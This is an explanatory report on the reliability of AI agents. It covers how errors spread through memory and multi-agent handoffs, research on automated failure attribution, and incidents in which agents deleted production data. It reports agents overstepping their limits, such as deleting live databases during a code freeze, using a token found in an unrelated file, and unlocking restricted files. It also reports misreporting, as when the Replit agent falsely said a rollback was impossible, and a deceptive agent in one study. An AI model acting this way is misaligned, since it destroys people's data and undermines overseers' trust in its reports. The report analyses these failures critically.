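Newer models are better at noticing that a tool is missing. One task in *AgentAbstain* required a verification tool that the agent didn't have. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed this out and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. In another task, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash silently used an unsuitable substitute, while five other models refused to. These are individual cases, but they fit the pattern in Kaynar and colleagues' results, since a missing tool is much easier to notice than missing rows.

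### Recovering from errors and repeating them

Agents recover from some uncaught errors, though the simple arithmetic treats them all as permanent. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents reached the right answer in 45.6% of the runs with faults, for instance by trying again or finding the data elsewhere. If an agent corrected half of its mistakes before they did harm, the effective error rate would fall from 2% to 1%, and the risk over ten steps would fall from 18.3% to 9.6%.

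Recovery sometimes requires more access than an agent should have. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on tasks with a locked file rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama model's rose only from zero to 4.2%. Unlocking the file counted as a successful repair in the experiment, but in a company somebody may have locked it on purpose, and an agent that unlocks it no longer works under least privilege.

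*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Asking the model to verify its work did not fully solve this. Showing it only the most recent turns helped much more, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older information.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises related experiments in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, including in larger models. But self-conditioning disappeared in "thinking" mode, where a model reasons at length before it answers. A constant 2% error rate is therefore probably too optimistic for long tasks with models that don't reason first. The difficulty of each step also matters, because models that only had to add one each time kept count reliably,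 while others lost track of a running total.

### False and outdated memories

An error in memory can reappear long after the task that produced it. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a correct and a false version of the same reply for each of 144 conversations. They let the false version affect only the model's memory, only the user's next question, both or neither. In two small models of about 7 billion parameters, errors generally faded over time, but those that entered through memory lasted longer. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the questions removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. Some errors disappeared from ordinary answers but returned when the researchers asked about them directly. For the company with the misread invoice, this suggests correcting the supplier's record as well as telling the next agent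 the right amount.

It helps to store the evidence alongside the conclusion. *MemDoctor* (2026) traced deliberately distorted records through the memory of a model that handles text and images. The distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the false record. The increase was 68 points when the model had no other evidence, but only 10 points when other records or stored images supported the right answer. The experiment covered only 20 scenes and one model, but keeping a copy of the original invoice next to the extracted amount is an easy precaution, provided that agents can see the copy.

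A memory can also be true when an agent stores it and become false later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly invalidates an old record. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that then plans a cycling commute has failed, even though nobody told it to delete the old record. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, the best result among the existing models and memory systems, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% correctly.

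In the simpler scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised an outdated fact 92% of the time when the researchers asked about it directly, but only 30% of the time when the question took the old fact for granted. An instruction to pay "the usual €48,000" would make the same kind of assumption. Chao and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0% with a memory system that checks which old records are still valid whenever new information arrives. They designed both the system and the benchmark, so the system may do less well elsewhere.

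Agents don't always use what they retrieve from memory, though. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct value was among the retrieved memories in 55 episodes on the hardest tasks, but the agent used it in only 30. This isn't reassuring, because an agent that ignores true records as well as false ones isn't checking them. The same study found that a language model choosing what to store accepted corrupted records that fixed pattern rules had rejected.

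Many agents also store their own past runs as examples for later tasks. For an agent that plans routes for a car, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared memories of the agent's own imperfect runs with versions containing the correct routes. The agent did worse with its own runs under every storage strategy.

Deleting a bad memory may not stop an agent from repeating the error, according to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that one supplier's invoices leave out the last zero, and stores this as a rule. It then pays ten times the amount on several invoices and keeps records of the payments. Even if somebody deletes the rule, the agent may infer it again from the records. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". Their evidence is an association between older and newer rules, so it doesn't establish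 that the older rules caused the newer ones.

One proposal is to keep the records but discard the rules after each task, so that the agent has to work out fresh guidance every time. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. However, the bad records remain and can still mislead the agent.

### Messages from other agents

The checker in the invoice example relies on another agent's message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar handoff, in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent, with its own evidence, gives the final one. They tested five receiving models on five sets of questions, with and without the draft. The draft often helped when the receiver would otherwise have been wrong. But in 297 of the 2,667 cases (11.1%) in which the receiver was right without the draft,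 it was wrong with it. This rate reached 32% for one combination of model and question set. The 2,667 cases include some in which the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher.

Receivers mostly copied the draft's error rather than just getting confused. In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the final answer was the specific wrong answer in the draft. Reversing the draft's conclusion while keeping the receiver's evidence the same shifted accuracy accordingly. Having another attempt didn't explain the effect. In one comparison, 17 correct answers became wrong when the receiver saw the draft, and two became wrong when it didn't.

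Labelling the draft as unverified tool output did not reliably reduce the copying, and neither did telling the receiver to prioritise its own evidence or letting it answer once before seeing the draft. Pointing out exactly where the draft was wrong worked best, but this requires already knowing where the error is. Removing drafts helped when they were wrong but lowered accuracy by 21–25 percentage points when they were right. For a filter to be worthwhile, between 66% and 94% of the drafts it removed would have to be wrong, depending on the task.

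An override rate of 11.1% is far below the 94.7% rate at which agents in Yang and colleagues' tests adopted a false claim from a reading report. The models and tasks were different, but Yang and colleagues' agents also could not read the document themselves. The checker would be in the same position if it received only the extracted amount. Giving it the invoice would probably prevent many errors, though Gong and colleagues' results suggest that it would still approve some figures that the invoice contradicts.

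Agents that keep talking to each other don't seem to correct false claims very often. Xie and colleagues planted errors in groups of agents and fitted a simple model to how the errors spread. If *s* is the probability that an agent holds a false claim, the probability that it holds the claim in the next round is (1 − *δ*)*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*. Here *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim, by correcting or forgetting it, and *f* is the chance that it picks the claim up from others. In the main version of the model, *δ* was between 0 and 0.025 for four arrangements of agents. Even at 0.025, an agent that had accepted a claim would have about a 78% chance of keeping it for ten rounds. Xie and colleagues estimated these values from the overall spread of errors rather than by counting individual corrections.

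A false claim can outlast its source. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents that each held part of the evidence could work out the facts together if all were honest. One deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence was enough to prevent this, and honest agents could go on repeating the false claim after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but left it uncertain instead of correct. The study recommends keeping first-hand evidence separate from repetition. If the orchestrator, the checker and the payment agent all repeat the same figure of €48,000, the company still has only one reading of the invoice.

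## Finding the agent and step that failed, 2025

When several agents have repeated a false figure, someone has to find the step that produced it. Until May 2025, developers mostly did this by reading traces themselves. That month, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that a language model could do it instead. They named the problem automated failure attribution, defined it formally and published a set of labelled failures called Who&When. Most later research on the problem uses their definition and data.

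### What makes an error decisive

Zhang and colleagues treat a run as a sequence of steps, with one agent acting at each. *Z*(*τ*) is 1 if the run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. If an agent makes a mistake at step *t* of a failed run *τ*, then *τ*′ is the run that results from replacing that action with a correct one, keeping everything before it, and adjusting what follows. The mistake is a decisive error if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0, meaning that the correction turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

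In the invoice example, correcting either the reader at step 2 or the checker at step 4 could make the run succeed, so the definition selects the reader, which acted first. The orchestrator could have prevented the error at step 1 by sending the invoice to two readers, but the definition covers only mistakes, and sending an invoice to one reader isn't a mistake.

Choosing the earliest error is a convention. It suits an engineer who wants to repair the reader, but a manager who wants to know why the check failed would care more about step 4. (In 2026, other researchers challenged the assumption that a failure has a single cause.)

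The definition is also vague about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions change "to ensure correctness", which seems to assume that no later mistakes occur. Others let the run continue from the corrected step. Suppose the payment agent also had the wrong bank account for the supplier. The reader's error is still decisive if later actions are assumed to be correct. But if the run continues from the corrected step, the payment agent sends €4,800 to the wrong account, and the run has no decisive error because no single correction would make it succeed.

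### The Who&When dataset

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are real-world questions from two public benchmarks for AI assistants, GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm called CaptainAgent built 126 of the systems by assembling a team of agents for each question. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand, and it produced 58 of the runs. Its orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, open files, and write and run code.

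The hand-built system's runs average 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the generated systems, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). The longest of the hand-built system's runs has 130 steps.

Three experts labelled the failures, recording the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation for each. They first divided the traces and marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15–30% of each expert's total. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and finally checked one another's work. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They spent much of that time working out what an agent could have known. If a browsing agent failed to find a fact, for example, the expert had to visit the same websites to see whether it was there.

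The labels are informed judgements, because the experts read what happened but did not correct a step and run the system again. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that this does not match the definition, which depends on what would have happened if the step had been corrected.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that in 26 of the hand-built system's 58 runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The Who&When label names an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, usually the one that browses the web. That agent may well have made a serious mistake earlier, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong, but they leave out the event that ended the run.

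### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the trace from the beginning and decides after each step whether it contains a mistake. It stops at the first one it finds.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then divides that half in two, and continues until one step is left.

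In the invoice example, a model reading the trace step by step should stop at step 2, if the trace includes the invoice. A model using binary search would first have to choose between steps 1–3 and steps 4–6. It might choose steps 4–6 because the money leaves the account there, and it could then never reach step 2.

The main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The averages below combine tests in which the model had the correct answer to the original question with tests in which it did not. The last column gives the average number of tokens, or short pieces of text, processed for each of the hand-built system's runs.

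| Method | Agent, generated | Agent, hand-built | Step, generated | Step, hand-built | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |

Overall, GPT-4o named the right agent at most 53.5% of the time, when it read everything at once, and found the right step at most 14.2% of the time, when it read step by step. Random guessing would average about 21% and 12%, so GPT-4o was useful for naming the agent but hardly better than chance at finding the step. When it didn't know the correct answer, all three methods did worse than chance at finding the step in the generated systems' runs. In the hand-built system's runs, the best of the three methods found the step 8.77% of the time.

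Reading everything at once probably helps the model find the agent that failed because it can compare what all the agents did. It is bad for finding the exact step because models have trouble picking out one detail from a long text. Reading step by step keeps the text short, but the model has to judge each step before reading what it led to.

However, the whole-trace method came within five steps of the labeled step in 43.1% of the hand-built system's runs, compared with 33.6% for reading step by step. That may be enough for an engineer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway.

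Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. The model first read the whole trace to choose an agent, then examined only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy in the hand-built system's runs to 12.3%, but it used almost nine times as much text as reading the trace once. Among models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8% by reading step by step, while DeepSeek R1 reached 6.9%.

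All three methods made many errors about individual runs, but each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in Magentic-One. That might be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the three methods with newer models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Binary search was now the best at finding the step, with an accuracy of 31.5–37.5% across all 184 runs, compared with 22.3–27.2% for reading step by step and 14.7–17.9% for reading everything at once. But when the models read everything at once, they were within one step of the label about 46% of the time, so many of their errors were off by only one step, and some may be simple miscounts.

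### AgenTracer and labels made by rerunning

Each expert label took nearly half an hour, so collecting enough to train a model was impractical. A separate team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), produced labels automatically in *AgenTracer*, which they later presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. They ran six multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks, changed individual steps, and checked whether the outcome changed.

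An analyser agent that knows the correct answer starts at the first step of a failed run. It writes a small correction that does not reveal the solution, and the system reruns everything from that point. If the run still fails, the analyser restores the original step and tries the next one. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error.

The researchers took successful runs, corrupted a randomly chosen step in each, and reran the steps that followed. If a run then failed, they knew the corrupted step was the cause.

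Rerunning the system with corrected steps is much closer to the formal definition than reading traces, but a rerun can succeed by luck because an agent may behave differently each time. The published procedure reruns the system once per correction and stops at the first success, so it is biased towards labelling early steps as the error. Suppose the real error is at step 10 and each rerun has a 5% chance of avoiding it by luck. The chance of wrongly labelling one of the first nine steps is then 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Rerunning also requires a safe copy of the environment. Without one, the payment agent in the invoice example could pay the supplier again on every attempt.

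The team collected more than 2,000 labelled failures and used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Half of the score depended on naming the right agent, and half on how close the named step was to the right one. The exact step received full credit for that half, a step one away received 61%, and a step two away received 14%.

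Without knowing the correct answer, the original Qwen3-8B found the step that failed in 3.5% of the hand-built system's runs and 5.6% of the generated ones. Training raised those figures to 20.7% and 37.3%, roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, which scored 19.0% and 38.8%. The trained model was clearly better at naming the agent, scoring about 64% on both sets, compared with 50–51% for Claude Sonnet 4.

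In one case, agents had to find which region sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, and they wrongly answered "North". The untrained model attributed the failure to a programming error at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4 indicated that the error at step 6 might have a deeper cause but did not identify it. AgenTracer traced the failure to step 2, where the web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

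The team also gave AgenTracer's explanations to systems that had failed a task and let them try again over three rounds. Performance improved by 4.8–14.2%. An older method, CRITIC, in which GPT-4.1 criticised the failed attempt, made one of the systems worse. The improvement with AgenTracer is better evidence of practical value than an accuracy score, because it shows that the explanations can help a system even when many of them identify the wrong step.

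### Why the task is hard

Long traces give the model more opportunities to go wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero on the longest traces, which had 93 to 130 steps. The accuracy of the step-by-step method fell particularly sharply, and false alarms could explain this. If the decisive error is at step 50 and a model wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, it has about a 37% chance of reaching the error. It may also stop at a real mistake that the agents later corrected.

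Trace length can't be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the traces of the hand-built system's runs. Using the original method and reading each trace all at once, the model found the right step in only 3.5% of them. With A2P, which guides the model's reasoning but still has it read the whole trace in one pass, it found the right step in 29.3%.

Steps also depend on each other, so a single error makes many later steps look wrong. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the decisive error from the steps that merely carry it forward and from the symptom at the end. In the invoice example, the €48,000 payment at step 6 is the most visible symptom, but the payment agent only carried out its instruction.

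Deng and colleagues give an example from Who&When in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, the web-browsing agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* and counted *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. The answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The error is at step 16, and to find it a model has to compare the table from step 12 with how the second agent used it.

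Some failures have no false statement to trace. An agent can repeat the same unsuccessful action until it runs out of time, and the decisive error may then be the instruction that started the loop or the failure to try something else. Liao and colleagues built a method that looks for both such loops and spreading errors. Without loop detection, its step accuracy on runs from the generated systems fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

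Another difficulty is that nobody may know the correct answer. A developer testing a system usually has it, but a company whose agents are already at work may learn that €48,000 was wrong only when the supplier returns the extra money. The answer shows that something went wrong but not where, and knowing it doesn't always help. Giving GPT-4o the answer raised its step-by-step accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5% on the generated systems' runs but lowered it from 8.8% to 7.0% on the hand-built system's. In AgenTracer's tests, Qwen3-Coder named the responsible agent in the hand-built system more accurately without the answer (60.4%) than with it (51.7%).

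The trace of a failed run often contains enough evidence to recognise the error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 68 of the 95, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. A Claude model did the analysis and no person has checked it systematically, but the pattern matches the experiments in which agents expressed doubt about a tool's result and used it anyway.

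A model's internal activity may also contain information about the failed step that its answers leave out. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models reading traces. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the generated systems' runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the classifier was trained on labelled failures and the model was not. The classifier could have learned patterns specific to the dataset, such as where in a run the labelled errors tend to be. But when the researchers strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and the parts that write the answer, the model's accuracy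 rose to 30.2%.

### The best scores on Who&When

The best methods of 2026 help the model decide which steps to read and how they are connected. DuoTrace, introduced in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), learns what successful runs look like and picks out the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed one. It passes these steps and their neighbours to another attribution method, such as CORRECT, which uses patterns from earlier failures. Adding DuoTrace improved all six methods its developers tried, raising accuracy in identifying the failed step by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

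DeFA maps which steps used information from earlier ones, traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards, and evaluates whether correcting each would have prevented the failure. EMFA, Liao and colleagues' method, works backwards from the final failure and considers at most four candidates. CoLFA also starts from the final result and follows handoffs between agents and repeated figures or phrases to select the steps worth reading in full.

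| Method | Date | Model | Agent | Step | Step, hand-built only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | September 2025 | Trained Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 32.1% | 20.7% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | August 2026 | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.3% | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| EMFA | October 2026 | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| DeFA | October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | – |
| CoLFA | November 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% | 29.3% |
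| CoLFA | November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% | 32.8% |

DeFA's 52.7% is the highest step score on the full dataset, but DeFA is only five runs ahead of DuoTrace with CORRECT, too few to say which method is better. The conditions also differ; for example, CoLFA had the correct answers to the original questions, while EMFA did not.

EMFA uses GPT-4o, as Zhang and colleagues did. Without the correct answer, the best basic method found the failed step in 8.8% of the hand-built system's runs with this model, while EMFA found it in 32.8%. Much of the progress since 2025 therefore comes from better methods, not just better models.

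Better models help too. Zheng and colleagues gave traces directly to several recent models, using what appears to be a subset of the data. Claude Opus 4.8 found the failed step in 39.3% of the hand-built system's runs, and Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the generated systems' runs. On the full set of hand-built runs, the DuoTrace team reports a higher step score, 41.4%, for FAMAS, which reruns each failed task many times and compares the actions in successful and failed attempts. But FAMAS needs the correct answer, and it found the step in only 23.8% of the generated systems' runs.

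Scores are much higher on a successor dataset, Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted an error at a known step. DeFA found the step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs. But inserting an error may leave clues that make it easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one part of Who&When Pro, a text-game agent's runs contain no written reasoning after the inserted error. There, choosing the last step with reasoning finds the right step 99.7% of the time.

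Performance is far lower on very long runs. LongRCA, another set of labelled failures, contains 1,140 runs with an average of 156 steps. CoLFA, which had the best result in Luo and colleagues' comparison, found the exact step in 23.6% of these runs and came within five steps of it in 36.2%.

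## Agents that destroyed data and the disputes over blame, 2025–2026

Researchers who study failure attribution usually have a complete trace and no stake in the answer. After an agent deletes a company's data, the public has only a few posts, screenshots and press statements, mostly from parties who want someone else to be blamed. These parties often agree on which command deleted the data but disagree about who was at fault.

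### Replit, July 2025

On 18 July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, posted that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his live production database, which held real records. He was using the agent in what NDTV calls a 12-day coding experiment. The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), it also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

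The freeze and the instruction were only text for the model to follow. The agent could still reach the live database, so a single wrong command was enough to delete its data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". There was no barrier between development, where programmers try things out, and the live system. Replit began separating the development and live databases automatically, and Fortune (2025) reports that it also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

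The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data, so relying on its report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

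Lemkin said Replit "went rogue". Masad accepted the blame on the company's behalf, offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it had no other vendor to blame.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

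*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's rebuttal to about 20 February. Amazon blamed "user error", a role with the wrong access settings, and said that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving AI tools, and Amazon called that report "entirely false".

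Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved. According to Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this employee had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but here the agent had its operator's permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

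The two accounts are largely compatible. The wrong access settings explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it planned to. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but that doesn't mean a person would have tried. Judging that would require knowing what the engineers asked Kiro to do and what it had found before it acted, and Amazon's statement doesn't include a log of Kiro's actions. Neither account is disinterested, since the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon has a product to protect.

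In similar failures involving Replit and Amazon, an agent had access to a live system that it should not have had. Replit's chief executive treated this as a defect in the company's product, while Amazon treated it as an employee's mistake. One likely reason for the difference is that Replit was answering a paying customer who had done nothing unusual, whereas the user at Amazon was a member of staff.

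### An engineer follows outdated advice, March 2026

Amazon's shopping website and app failed for some customers in early March 2026. More than 22,000 people reported problems, and some couldn't see prices or pay, according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times then reported on internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" whose factors included changes made with the help of generative AI.

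Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not identify the outage, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the one that drew 22,000 complaints.

Here a person relied on model output and made the change with their own access. Nobody checked the advice carefully enough against the current state of the system, and Amazon acknowledged that its systems then let the mistake have a wider effect than it should have. The company has updated its internal guidance.

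Amazon again attributed the incident to user error and said that the cause was "unrelated to AI". This is hard to reconcile with its own description, since better advice would presumably have prevented the mistake. Amazon could more defensibly argue that the tool may have read the wiki correctly and that the problem began with whoever left the page out of date. The engineer still had no easy way to notice that the advice was outdated, because advice from an old page looks the same as advice from a current one.

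The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists an April 2025 case in which a support chatbot for the coding tool Cursor reportedly invented a login policy. Some customers believed the policy was real and cancelled their subscriptions.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026, it was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and a company called Railway hosted its database. Cursor is a product of Anysphere, according to The Stack, and SpaceX bought it in June, after the incident. Some reporters confused these companies. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, described Cursor as Railway's editor.

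PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, and searched for an API token, a string that gives software access to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway the delete command. The volume contained the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

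Smith (2026) says in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used an AWS key. Crane and Railway both say it used a Railway token, and the command they both published went to Railway's own address.

Crane and Railway disagree about what kinds of token were available. Crane had created his to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", able to do anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to get. Both seem partly right. A token limited to staging should have blocked the deletion. But apart from a separate login system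 for outside apps, none of the options he lists would have limited a token to one kind of operation, such as changing domains.

Several safeguards could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless:

| Safeguard | Situation on 24 April | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | In place, but nothing enforced them | Cursor, PocketOS |
| Token for staging only | Available, but PocketOS had one for its whole account | PocketOS, Railway |
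| Confirmation before deletion | None for commands sent by software | Railway |
| Delay before deletion | 48 hours on Railway's website, none for commands sent by software | Railway |
| Backup outside the volume | Railway had one, but Crane did not know whether it could recover the data | Railway, PocketOS |

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway later recovered it from its off-site disaster backups. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery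 as apparently complete.

Crane blamed Cursor for an agent that broke its own safety rules, and Railway for its tokens, its backups and the lack of any confirmation. He put off discussing the model's responsibility. He did not list PocketOS as a cause, although it had kept the token where the agent could read it. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything, but also acknowledged that the agent had used an old route without Railway's usual delay. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to that route.

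Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Cursor later told The Stack, in a dispute over an unrelated security bug, that it works under a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which files and tools to bring into their environment. Cursor was not talking about PocketOS, but the same reasoning would make PocketOS responsible for the token.

### The Swedish television season, October 2026

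On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a fully edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server holding the finished material, and that hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

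Tom's Hardware put the claim in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated it as disputed from the first day. TV4 investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved, and that a backup had failed. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the same explanation. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the raw footage survives, so the season needs a new edit and will premiere in 2027.

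TV4's version is more credible because it comes from a named executive after an investigation, and "human error" is an unflattering explanation. Outsiders can't verify it without the server's records, and even those might show only which account ran the deletion. But on the available evidence, this was not an agent failure. The case is a warning about attribution because the story of an agent wiping a server was easy to believe after a year of similar reports. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

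### What an agent's apology is worth

Reports of these incidents often include the agent's own explanation of its failure. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score, according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and reported that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). In September, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*).

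Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the data, and it answered that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle" it was given. He took this explanation as strong evidence, describing it as "the agent on the record, in writing".

But an explanation is model output too. When Crane asked his question, the model generated a plausible reply from the text of the session, which would normally include its instructions, the command and the result. That text shows what the agent did but not the calculations that led the model to write the command, so the model couldn't refer back to them. The question also implied that the agent was at fault. Because training rewards answers that people rate highly, a model may well produce a thorough apology whether or not the reasons in it are the real ones.

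In the invoice example, the company might ask the reader agent why it reported €48,000. The agent could blame a smudge over the decimal point, even if the invoice was spotless, and the company might then buy a better scanner without fixing the real problem.

Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the database, a much simpler question than what its own motives were. Its claim to have panicked is even less reliable, because people often use that word to explain a hasty mistake, and a model trained on their writing can use it without anything like panic having occurred.

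Investigators can still check some of what an agent writes. For the PocketOS explanation, they would need different evidence for each statement:

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| It deleted the volume, and nobody had asked it to | The trace and Railway's records |
| Its rules prohibited this | The text of the rules |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | The trace, if it lists every page and file the agent opened |
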